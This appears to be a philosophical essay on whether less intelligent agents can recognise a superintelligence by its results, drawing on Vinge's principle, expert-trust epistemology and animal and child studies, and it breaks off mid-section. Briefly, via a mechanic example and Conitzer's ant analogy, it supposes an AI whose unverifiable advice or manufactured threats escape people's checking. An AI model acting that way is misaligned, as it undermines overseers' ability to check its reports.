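# Can a Less Intelligent Agent Recognise a Superintelligence by Its Results?

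## The question and two ways of judging a mind

Philosophers and AI researchers use the word superintelligence for a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the debate about such minds concerns what they would do and whether people could control them. A narrower question is whether people could recognise one. Someone who cannot follow a stronger mind's reasoning can still look at its results, such as the games it wins or the predictions it gets right. How much a weaker judge can learn from results is partly a question about intelligence and partly one about expertise. Plato already raised the question about expertise when he asked how a layman could tell a doctor from an impostor.

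### The ladder argument

The pessimistic answer usually takes the form of a comparison. A dog cannot grasp a child's mind, nor a child an adult's, and people would stand in the same position towards a superintelligence. The lower rungs vary, and the online essay *Why do people think humans are stupid* mentions ants and earthworms as popular choices. Written out with its premises, the argument goes like this:

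1. A dog cannot follow a child's reasoning, and a young child cannot follow an adult's.
2. They fail because they are less intelligent than the mind in front of them.
3. A superintelligence would exceed adult humans by a gap at least as wide.
4. So adult humans could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning.
5. So adult humans could not tell that it was a superintelligence.

Line 5 does not follow from line 4 without the extra premise that a mind can recognise a stronger one only by following its reasoning. Dogs and children would support that premise only if they also failed to notice greater ability, which experimenters can test.

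Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environment. This is close to a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Under that measure, as Alexander (2019) roughly summarises it in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the more intelligent of two systems earns more reward on average across an infinite range of environments. Defining intelligence by performance slightly favours the view that a less intelligent agent can recognise a superintelligence by its results, because it makes intelligence something results can show. Readers who think intelligence lies in how an agent reaches its answers will want more evidence than correct answers.

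Lines 2 and 3 also assume that minds fall on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes a nonlinear model, in which even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. If that is right, neither one silly error nor one brilliant performance, on an IQ test for example, can settle whether a mind has outstanding general intelligence. *Why do people think humans are stupid* questions line 3 for a different reason. The human brain looks like a universal learner, the concepts that no human can fully grasp seem to be those too large for working memory, and people can extend working memory with pen and paper. On this view, people may be closer to the best possible bounded mind than to a honeybee. The essay offers this as a suspicion, without measurements, so it casts doubt on line 3 but does not refute it.

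### What Vinge's principle excludes

The best-known argument for something like line 4 began with a rejected story. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had written "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee made artificially smarter. The important story would have been the sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines minds greater than human ones faces the same problem. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web page about the episode, interprets Campbell as believing that nobody can describe superhuman mental processes in terms humans would understand.

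The principle later named after Vinge concerns prediction rather than description, which makes it easier to argue for. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The entry's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If a weaker player could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, that player could make the same moves and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that the player is weaker.

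Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalises this into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is. The chess case shows that this last step holds only if the predictor works without help, in the time available, and in every position. A person who predicts Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of Deep Blue does not become a grandmaster by doing so. Arbital rules out this case with the words "without machine aid".

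Under those conditions, the principle rules out predicting a stronger agent's actions exactly and consistently in a rich domain, but the ladder argument requires it to rule out much more.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected, correctly, that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so arrive at every move, though the reader granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A weaker mind may therefore be able to reconstruct a stronger one's steps slowly, even if it can't keep up.

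A chess player who would never have found a sacrifice may still see its point ten moves later, so failing to predict a move does not mean failing to understand it afterwards. Yampolskiy quotes a stronger thesis, called strong cognitive uncontainability, which makes such later understanding less likely. A strongly uncontainable agent wins by means that people did not think of, could not have invented and would not understand if shown them beforehand. One argument for expecting such agents is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they belonged to the same species. But the thesis needs its own defence because it does not follow from Vinge's principle, and it too is about what people could see in advance. A tenth-century army fighting a twentieth-century one could have recognised that it was losing without knowing any physics.

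Predicting outcomes is different from predicting actions, since an observer can grow surer that a chess program will win while growing less sure of its next move. Yampolskiy collects several views on what else would stay predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects economic rationality to explain part of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, and thinks we could learn much about the world they would make from their values. Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics exclude some futures whatever anybody wants. A thought experiment about a giant alien machine is the most useful for the present question. The people who find it do not know its purpose, but they recognise metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently. From the quality of the design, they infer that the builders may have been superhumanly intelligent. They make this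 judgement from the result alone, with no access to the builders' reasoning. They need a standard of success, such as knowing what a good cable is, but they do not need the builders' skill.

Some domains are also simple enough for people to solve completely. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better. People would understand all its moves there, and for the same reason could not recognise it by them.

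A stronger agent in a rich domain will be unpredictable, but unpredictability alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence, because weaker systems can be unpredictable too. A random number generator is one example. Yampolskiy also quotes the case of a program that is less competent overall than a human but still produces surprising strategies, because it searches a part of the space of options that humans handle badly.

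### A theorem about knowing another agent's code

Alexander proved a formal result related to Vinge's principle for heavily idealised agents. Each agent sits in an empty room and has all eternity to list the mathematical facts it knows. It knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and some computer program could print the whole list.

Alexander ranks these agents by the ordinals they know. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and beyond. A computer program names an ordinal if everything it prints is also a name, and it names the smallest ordinal above all those that its outputs name. So a program that stops at once and prints nothing names 0, a program that prints only that program names 1, and a program that goes on forever printing names for 0, 1, 2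 and the rest names ω. The rank of an agent X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal for which X knows a name. Alexander conjectures that each real advance to higher ordinals takes new creativity, because anyone who has an old trick can already repeat it indefinitely.

The theorem, in its informal version, is that if X knows Y's code and also knows that Y is truthful, then |X| > |Y|. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives a proof in nearly plain language:

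1. From Y's code, X constructs a program P that would print every name Y could ever come up with. X does not have to run P.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really is a name.
3. By the definition of a name, P is then a name as well, and X knows this.
4. P names the smallest ordinal above all those Y knows names for, and that ordinal is |Y|.
5. Since |X| lies above every ordinal for which X knows a name, |X| > |Y|.

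The conclusion resembles Vinge's principle in form. An agent cannot know both of these things about another agent that ranks at least as high. The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that an agent cannot even know both about itself.

Both conditions are demanding. Knowing the code means having a complete procedure for generating everything the other agent knows. Knowing that the agent is truthful means knowing, for every statement it could ever put on its list, that if the statement appears there, it is true. Someone who judges by results knows neither. They know only that a certain number of past answers were right, which is compatible with the next one being wrong, and they may have no idea how the agent arrived at any of them. The theorem therefore does not apply to recognition by results.

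Alexander's own examples also suggest that an agent can trust a higher-ranked one because its knowledge of that agent is incomplete. In the 2019 paper by Alexander, an agent's mathematics professor tells it that a certain large limit, called ε₀, is an ordinal. The agent trusts the professor, who may well outrank it, and adds ε₀ to its list. In the 2020 paper by Alexander, two agents write a third together, and each keeps its share of the code secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the third agent, but neither knows its full code, so the theorem no longer prevents it from ranking above both.

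Another reason for care is that the ranking covers what agents know, while the definition of intelligence above concerns what they do. Alexander concedes that the lower-ranked agent may seem better at solving problems and may be faster, perhaps so much faster that the higher-ranked agent could not feasibly simulate it. Alexander also concedes that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals.

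### From the doctor to the expert

Vinge and Alexander start from what the weaker party cannot have, while writers on expertise ask what it can do. The first answer, in Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), is discouraging. Socrates and Critias examine the idea that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks whether someone with only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. They would have to question the doctor about health and disease and find out whether his words were true and his acts right, which nobody can do without knowing medicine. So only another doctor can do it, and in general one can recognise only one's "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

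The claim about acts is the weak part of the argument. Judging whether a treatment was correct by medical standards may take a doctor, but a layperson can sometimes see that the patient got up and walked.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, accepts most of the discouraging part but still defends the layman. He argues that a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something, even if the layman has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the evidence and might not understand it. He says training would not always help. After his own losing struggle with freshman calculus, he suspects that he could never possess the evidence for relativity physics, however long he worked at it. He is in roughly the same position with physics as everyone is with a superintelligence under the ladder argument, but he still thinks his belief in relativity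 is rational.

Hardwig admits that, as a layman, he could spot only the more obvious quacks among supposed experts, and that to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other doctors, but then he depends on them too. He also holds that a layman's reasons for believing an expert are only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi rejects this thesis in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called this kind of trust "blind", and that word provoked the most influential reply.

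Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson can sometimes be rationally justified in trusting an expert. His novice faces two experts who disagree, has no opinions in their field that he can rely on, and will not become an expert before he must decide. Much of what the experts tell him is esoteric, meaning that it belongs to their field and he cannot establish whether it is true. Some of it is exoteric, meaning that he can establish whether it is true, now or later.

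Goldman then distinguishes two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on that basis. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener judges the expert's performance. For example, one expert may answer every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. The listener cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but may infer that greater expertise best explains the difference, and therefore that the first expert is more likely to be right. In Goldman's terms, the expert has reasons R for the conclusion, and the novice may lack R entirely but still have different reasons, R*, for believing that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than the rival.

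Goldman drew this distinction for arguments, but this report extends it to minds. Direct assessment means judging a mind by following its reasoning and finding it good. Indirect assessment means judging a mind by its results, record or performance, without following its reasoning. The extension has two drawbacks. Goldman's listener hears at least some of the expert's premises, while someone who assesses a mind indirectly may hear only its answers. The extension also groups debating performance with track records, which Goldman treats as separate kinds of evidence.

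Four questions are easy to confuse here: whether the judge can follow the reasoning, whether the judge can check the result, whether the result shows intelligence, and whether people in fact accept what they cannot follow. Answering yes to one does not mean answering yes to the next. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts*, a handbook chapter with the same short title as Goldman's paper, illustrates the third question. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question at once. Max can therefore keep giving right answers without being a mathematician himself.

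### Five kinds of evidence

For the novice who must choose between two experts, Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence:

- A: the arguments that the experts present for their own views and against their rival's
- B: agreement from other putative experts
- C: appraisals by "meta-experts", including the credentials that experts have earned
- D: signs of interest or bias
- E: the experts' past track records

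He does not consider them equally good. Performance in argument (A) can mislead, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are. Interests (D) are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

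Agreement (B) depends on how the experts came to agree, and here Goldman uses some probability theory. Write X(H) for the fact that expert X believes a hypothesis H. On learning this, the novice should revise his opinion of H by the ratio

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H),

which compares how likely X was to believe H if it is true with how likely X was to believe it if it is false. If a second expert Y agrees, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

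P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

When Y believes whatever X believes, both parts of the second ratio equal 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose each expert is four times as likely to believe H when it is true than when it is false. Two experts who reached their views independently then give the novice a combined ratio of 16, while a guru with one disciple or a thousand gives only 4. This makes a superintelligence hard to judge, because no human peers could vouch for it from their own command of its field, and a thousand copies of the same system are much like the thousand disciples.

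That leaves the track record (E), which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. Using it would be circular if novices had to know the right answers already, but Goldman argues that they can learn them later, because a statement is esoteric or exoteric only from a particular standpoint, and standpoints change. Most people cannot check a predicted eclipse until the day arrives. Similarly, an owner who has no idea how to repair an air-conditioning system can tell after the repair that the room is getting cooler. If one person repeatedly gives answers that others can verify only later, they may infer that this person has information and a method that they lack, without learning what the method is.

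When there are many possible answers, finding the right one is unlikely to be luck. A doctor who finds the right medicine among tens of thousands has probably not guessed, and nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing the steps. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, the novice also has some reason to trust their pupils and the people they recommend. Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally have access to a track record, and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

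Grundmann is more sceptical about the list. He gives debating skill no substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert or better. He accepts track records for astrophysics and parts of physics and chemistry, but not for history, philosophy or mathematics, which do not make predictions in the required sense. He also notes that scientists check many predictions in laboratories, where outsiders could not read the results. He advises trusting science as an institution to select people who are at least minimally expert, and then following the consensus among them. This is sensible advice about human experts, but it gives little help with a mind that no scientific community has trained or could match.

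### Whether these methods help a novice

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), makes the sharpest attack on the whole approach. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and that the criteria are appropriate. But he denies that they can separate novices who trust well from novices who trust badly, because applying them properly takes the expertise that novices lack. Climate contrarians, for example, can field polished debaters with excellent credentials. They dismiss the consensus against them as groupthink, and assessing that charge takes inside knowledge of how much members of the field ought to defer to one another. They also point out that mainstream scientists have grants and prestige at stake.

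Track records are no more helpful in the cases that interest Levy, because the parties dispute the record. His example is the 2008 recession. Researchers have attributed to it at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. A novice has little chance of judging a record that specialists cannot agree on years later.

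Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, the philosophers' term for an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Trespassing experts are unreliable, and there is no reason to expect novices to do better. He argues that people really use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Those who trust the universities trust the holders of their degrees, while those who trust other institutions extend that trust to other people. His advice is to "trust well", which he concedes may not be very useful.

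The best reply starts from Levy's further concession that some records are "genuinely exoteric and easily understood". He adds that disputes with such records tend not to persist, so a novice who could use them has usually done so already. This limits what philosophers can usefully tell novices, but it hardly counts against track records. When a dispute ends because everyone could read the record, the method has worked, and a survey of the disputes that persist will leave that case out. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer from scratch. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have a defence more often than most philosophers think, provided they know how and to whom they ought to defer.

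Levy gives ChatGPT as an example. He has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, but he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working or has broken down. Telling a superhuman system from a merely competent one is much harder, and whether novices can do it will depend on whether they can still recognise success at that level.

Where they cannot, the objection stands, and Levy's example of the car mechanic explains why. A customer who feels the new brake pads grip has evidence that the mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but no good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Asking friends what their mechanics advise would not settle it, since the friends may drive differently or on different roads. Similarly, people could see that a superintelligence was good at proving theorems or winning games. But if it advised them to prevent a disaster that only it could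 foresee, and the disaster then failed to happen, they would have no good evidence that the advice had been needed.

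## Whether dogs, apes and children notice greater ability

Psychologists have tested indirectly whether animals and young children notice greater ability, usually by letting them watch or work with two partners, one who succeeds at a task and one who fails.

*Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons* (O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of the several possible reasons an animal might prefer a successful partner. In an outcome-based process, the animal learns that good things happen around a certain individual and seeks its company for as long as they do. In a competence-based process, the animal infers that the individual is skilled and expects it to succeed again at the same task, and perhaps at related ones. Grasping that another mind is superior would take more than either process, because the animal would have to represent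 the other as knowing or working out things that the animal itself could not.

### Dogs

Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2003), in *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, gave pet dogs and hand-raised wolves two simple tasks, opening a bin with meat inside and pulling a rope with meat on the end out of a cage. Over six practice trials, dogs and wolves got the meat about equally fast. The experimenters then made the tasks impossible by locking the bin or secretly tying the rope to the cage, and watched for two minutes. In the rope task, seven of nine dogs looked back at their owner, typically after trying for about a minute, but only two of seven wolves looked at the person with them. In the bin task, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves looked back.

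Miklósi and colleagues interpret the dog's glance as an attempt to start communicating, and suggest that domestication favoured dogs that looked at human faces. The test does not show that the dogs were appealing to someone more capable. It gave them no choice between a good helper and a bad one, so a dog that simply turned to the person who usually feeds it would have behaved in the same way. Looking back was also not linked to weaker problem-solving, since the wolves had been no quicker during practice.

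Hitomi Chijiiwa and colleagues did give dogs a choice, in a 2022 experiment that Hopkin describes in *Why Your Dog Might Think You're a Bonehead*. Sixty dogs watched two people handle transparent containers. One person opened two containers, each after a couple of twists of the lid, while the other tried to open two and gave up each time. Each person then received a third container, which held a treat for some dogs and was empty for the others. When there was a treat, female dogs looked longer at the competent person and were more likely to approach them. When the containers were empty, the dogs showed no preference.

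The empty containers are the best part of the design, because dogs that had merely come to like one person more should have preferred that person with or without food. The result fits a narrow kind of competence judgement, in which the dog expects this person to remove this sort of lid. But the effect appeared in only one sex, and if the sexes and conditions were balanced, each group had only about fifteen dogs. *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins* (Hirel, Marziliano and colleagues, 2026) adds some support by citing another experiment in which dogs favoured a skilful person over an unskilled one.

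Experiments on kindness suggest that dogs often learn little about people by watching them. Nitzschner, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) Evaluate Humans on the Basis of Direct Experiences Only*, found that dogs stayed longer near a person who had played with them than near one who had ignored them. Dogs that had only seen the two people treat another dog in these ways showed no preference. Kyoto University's *Do dogs judge you?* (2025) describes an experiment in which dogs watched one person feed another dog and a second person refuse to, and then dealt with both people themselves. Dogs of all ages chose between the two at chance level, even after direct experience. More experience can make a difference, though, as *Do dogs form reputations of humans?* mentions an earlier study in which dogs came to prefer a generous person after repeated interactions.

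Even a learned preference may have nothing to do with judging a mind. *Dog's Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a cooperative person always stood behind a container with food and a deceitful one behind an empty container. Dogs learned to go to the container with food. They also learned this when boxes of two colours replaced the people, and in a later choice test they preferred the "cooperative" box but not the cooperative person. A simple association between a cue and food explains what the dogs did with both the people and the boxes.

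Dogs represent something about human minds. *Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) finds solid evidence that dogs are sensitive to what others are attending to. But no experiment reviewed here shows a dog treating a person as someone who understands what the dog does not. The dog studies support the claim that dogs associate people with reward and, less securely, that they recognise one practical skill.

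### Chimpanzees and monkeys

Results from chimpanzees are clearer. In experiments published in 2006, researchers at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda placed food on an out-of-reach platform with a rope threaded through loops on it. Pulling both ends together brought the platform closer, but pulling only one end unthreaded the rope and lost the food. A chimpanzee could remove a wooden peg to let a partner in from the next room. In the second session of the first experiment, the eight chimpanzees opened the door in 97% of trials when the rope ends were three metres apart, too far for one animal to pull both, and in 30% when the ends were close enough to pull alone. They could tell, at least roughly, when they could not do the task alone.

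Six of these chimpanzees then chose between two partners they had never worked with at this task, one of whom had been much more successful at it with others. In six introductory trials they showed no preference, and five of the six picked the worse partner first. On a later day, five of the six picked the better partner first, and they chose him in 30 of the 34 trials in which they recruited anyone. The better partner also spent more time at the door and shook it more, which might have attracted attention, but he had done so just as much in the introductory trials, when they showed no preference.

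The chimpanzees therefore learned from very few results which partner was more effective. They tended to keep a partner after a success and switch after a failure, and about 74% of their choices followed this rule. An animal can follow it without any idea of ability, so Hirel and colleagues regard the chimpanzees' choices as possibly outcome-based. The chooser could also perform the task, since each chimpanzee pulled one end of the rope itself. The experiment shows that a chimpanzee can tell a good rope-puller from a bad one, but not that it can recognise a superior intellect.

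O'Hearn and colleagues tried to separate the two processes in three groups of Guinea baboons, one at Nuremberg Zoo and two wild groups in Senegal. They gave each group a box that released peanuts when one chosen male pulled a lever, and locked the lever whenever another animal tried. Each pull also fed the others. While the box was there, females in the male's own unit, the small family group around him, groomed him ten times as much as before and fought near him four times as often. Within two weeks of the box's removal, both behaviours had returned to their earlier levels. Males from the wider group ate large amounts of the food but did not change their behaviour towards him.

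O'Hearn and colleagues conclude that the females valued the male for the food and did not credit him with competence. The decline in grooming counts against the idea that they had come to see him as a good forager in general. It counts less against the idea that they thought he was good with that particular box, since they would then also have had little reason to keep grooming him once the box had gone.

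Hirel and colleagues met a similar difficulty with ten Tonkean macaques and nine brown capuchins. Each monkey saw one person open 24 food containers and another person fail to open 24. When the monkeys later chose who should handle a container, they picked the skilful person in 85 of 144 trials (59%), which did not differ reliably from chance. They had chosen the same person in only 35% of trials before the demonstrations, and Hirel and colleagues treat the rise as a real shift. Part of it may be an artefact, because they gave the unskilled role to whichever person a monkey first preferred, and a partly accidental preference would tend to fade anyway. The monkeys' gaze is better evidence. The time they spent looking at the unskilled person fell from 5.4 seconds before the demonstrations to 2.9 seconds afterwards, while both people were still working on containers with equal amounts of food.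 But an experimenter had fed the monkeys after the skilful person's successes, so they might have associated that person with food without judging the person's skill.

### Children and accurate speakers

Young children go further, and without a food reward. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two speakers naming familiar objects. One speaker named them correctly and the other named them incorrectly, as in calling a ball a shoe. The speakers then gave different names to objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which speaker had been right or wrong preferred the accurate speaker's new names, while those who could not trusted both speakers about equally.

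This experiment has the same structure as Goldman's solution for the novice. The first names are exoteric, meaning the child can check them, because it already knows what a ball is. It cannot check the new, esoteric names, and accepts them because of the speaker's record with the first. The child got no reward for preferring one speaker, and the new questions differed from the old ones, so simple association with a past outcome is a less natural explanation here than it is for the chimpanzees.

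Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often each speaker was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker even when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one speaker had made no mistakes, which suggests a single error was enough to lose their trust. In a 2020 set of meta-analyses of children aged three to six, Yu Tong, Fengling Wang and Judith Danovitch found that children generally favoured better-informed speakers. They tended to do so even when social traits, such as a familiar accent, favoured the other speaker.

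In these experiments, children recognise reliability from results and extend their trust to matters they cannot check, but the experiments do not show them ranking minds above their own level. The child can already name a ball, so it detects only that one adult falls below a standard it already has, and the mistake may look as much like joking or strangeness as ignorance. Such questions could not separate a good speaker from a brilliant one, since both would get everything right.

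### Knowing what mothers do not know

Other research asks whether children can conceive of a mind without ordinary human limits. In *God's Beliefs versus Mother's* (2001), Justin Barrett, Rebekah Richert and Amanda Driesenga adapted a standard false-belief test for children from Christian families, with a few dozen children in each of three experiments. A child saw a cracker box, said it contained crackers, and then found out that it held rocks. The experimenter asked what the child's mother and God would each think was in the closed box. The youngest children tended to say that both would think of rocks. By five or six, most said that their mother would wrongly expect crackers but that God would know about the rocks.

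The older children clearly understood that some minds might not be misled where a person would be. The younger children's answers are harder to interpret, because a three-year-old who thinks everybody knows what is in the box will give the right answer about God without any special idea of God. In a 2010 study by Jonathan Lane, Henry Wellman and Margaret Evans, children who were just starting to understand that people can be ignorant or mistaken often applied the same limits to God, and distinguished God from people only later. This suggests that the idea of an exceptional mind builds on an understanding of ordinary ones.

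This experiment comes closest of those here to showing a grasp of a superior mind, but the children did not have to recognise one. They had learned about God from other people and had no results to judge. The children also knew about the rocks, so they were crediting God with something they already knew but their mother did not. A child can therefore understand that a mind might know more than any human without being able to tell whether a particular mind does.

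### The parent analogy

Philosophers of religion have used the relation between child and parent to argue about a mind far above the human one, in their debate over the problem of evil. William Rowe argued that some suffering, such as that of a fawn dying slowly after a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good, and that this is evidence against an all-powerful and wholly good God. Stephen Wykstra replied in *The Humean Obstacle to Evidential Arguments from Suffering* (1984) that people should not expect to see God's reasons. He compared their chance of doing so to a one-month-old infant's chance of discerning why its parents allow it to suffer certain pains. This position and others like it became known as sceptical theism.

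Wykstra supported the comparison with a general rule about appearances. Someone may say "it appears that there is no reason for this" only if, supposing there were a reason, the situation would probably look different to them. In the terms of the ratio that Goldman used for agreement, the comparison is between

P(no reason visible | a reason exists) and P(no reason visible | no reason exists).

A doctor's needle hurts an infant in the same way whether or not the vaccine is worth having. The infant will almost certainly see no reason for the pain in either case, so it can learn almost nothing from failing to see one.

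Rowe answered that when a child must suffer for a purpose it cannot understand, loving parents stay close, comfort it and let it know that they love it, as far as they can. Many people who suffer greatly report no such comfort from God. On this reply, the relevant comparison is between how likely that silence would be with a loving parent present and how likely it would be without one. The two probabilities may differ greatly even when nobody can see the reasons for the suffering. Sceptical theists can respond that God may also have hidden reasons for staying silent.

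Wykstra's example of the infant supports the claim that a weaker mind may be unable to follow a stronger one's purposes, while Rowe's example of the comforted child shows that the weaker mind may still have evidence about the stronger one. Rowe's evidence is about love, though, and a devoted parent need not be clever. The response about hidden reasons for silence also makes it harder to judge an agent by its results. If every apparent failure might serve a purpose beyond the judge's understanding, then no failure counts against the agent, and its record cannot show much ability either. The children who trusted the accurate speaker could judge by results because calling a ball a shoe was simply wrong.

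### Minds that do not fit on one line

These experiments are hard to reconcile with a single ladder of intelligence. Miklósi and colleagues note that dogs do surprisingly well at some communicative tasks compared with chimpanzees, though few people would rank dogs above chimpanzees in overall intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, uses this kind of unevenness to argue against any single ranking.

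They also see intelligence as a matter of reaching goals in environments, but there are very many goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some and badly with others. Giving each agent a single score would require dividing the tasks into types, weighting each type and combining the results. One scoring model might give a system 3.56, while another equally reasonable one would give it a very different number. The choice of tasks also favours whoever chooses them. Humans cannot sense electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, so a dolphin that judged them on these skills would rank them low.

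Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind familiar or strange according to how much it thinks as we do. Their example of strangeness is an image classifier that labels most pictures correctly but mislabels one after changes too small for a person to see. They cite experiments in which the classifier was responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot perceive, although some researchers take such failures as proof that the system never learned the concept. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A judge who, like the three-year-olds, dismissed any speaker after one mistake would reject strange minds even where they were far better than the judge.

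A defender of the ladder can reply that two minds can sometimes be compared without a single scale. If one agent does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it ranks higher however anyone weights the tasks. A superintelligence would by definition come close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI that keeps some weaknesses is much more likely, but they do not show that an AI without any is impossible.

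The reply supports the idea of a higher rung, but not of a measurable distance between rungs. Being better at everything ranks one agent above another without measuring the gap between them, so it cannot establish that one gap is as wide as another, as line 3 of the ladder argument requires, or that two gaps would have the same effects.

### Whether humans are on the last rung

David Deutsch, a physicist, rejects the next rung for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

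1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. Thinking is a kind of computation, so no mind can do anything that lies beyond every universal computer.
3. People can create and criticise new explanations without any known limit on subject, and they can add memory and speed with writing and machines.
4. So another mind could be faster than people or hold more in memory, but it could not understand something that would remain closed to them for ever.

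Deutsch argues that people differ from dogs because they create explanations, and that no further step of this kind is possible. He expects any higher minds to differ from people only in speed and memory, differences that technology can reduce. He compares the idea of a world that only higher minds could explain to a belief in the supernatural.

Deutsch's argument depends heavily on line 3, the claim that people can come to understand whatever they can compute. Universal computation alone cannot support his conclusion, because a person who worked through Deep Blue's calculations with a pencil would produce its moves without seeing why they were good. The growth of science is some evidence for line 3, since people now explain things that once seemed beyond explanation. But the history of science can include only the ideas that people have managed to understand, so it would look much the same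 even if there were ideas they could never understand.

In an excerpt from a 2022 essay published by the Santa Fe Institute, where he is a professor, David Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food comes from processed rocks, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of similar material. The dog probably has no way of knowing that such ideas exist, and Wolpert wonders which ideas people are likewise unable to know about. He calls language, mathematics and science our greatest cognitive prostheses, and asks what even they might leave out. He also suggests that people might get past their limits by meeting an alien intelligence or by building a computer that could investigate what its makers cannot comprehend.

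Wolpert raises suspicions and questions but does not refute Deutsch. Dogs have no explanations, so they are a doubtful model for people, who have many. But Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time. An explanation that took a million years to follow would not help someone who had to judge its author now. For that person, a very large difference in speed and memory might be as hard to overcome as a difference in kind.

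Wolpert's dog can also learn, without understanding metallurgy, that people can get food out of cans and that it cannot. The dogs in Chijiiwa's experiment may have learned something similar about lids. A creature can learn this whether or not it could ever understand the full explanation. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually follow a superintelligence's reasoning as well as see its results, but if Wolpert's suspicion is right, they would sometimes have only the results to go by.

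Even a result like the can would sometimes mislead. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and take satisfaction in killing anteaters near the colonies. To get more of this satisfaction, the humans breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the ants and spear them, sometimes too late. The ants have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain one to them even afterwards. An ant that kept a record of its protectors would be right that they were very good at killing anteaters, but it would have no way of recording where the anteaters came from.

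## Adults judging people cleverer than themselves

A preschooler can stop trusting a speaker who calls a ball a shoe, but adults often have to judge people whose mistakes they could not spot. Psychologists have asked strangers to guess people's intelligence from short films, had students mark the tests of students who did better, and collected colleagues' opinions of very intelligent managers. The gaps in ability in these studies are tiny compared with the gap in the ladder argument, but the researchers usually have test scores to compare with the judgements.

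### How well people judge intelligence

Psychologists who compare impressions of people's intelligence with those people's test scores typically find a correlation of about 0.3, where 0 would mean that the impressions carried no information about the scores and 1 would mean that they matched perfectly. If impressions and scores both follow a bell curve, a judge whose impressions correlate with the scores at 0.3 will rate the more intelligent of two random people higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

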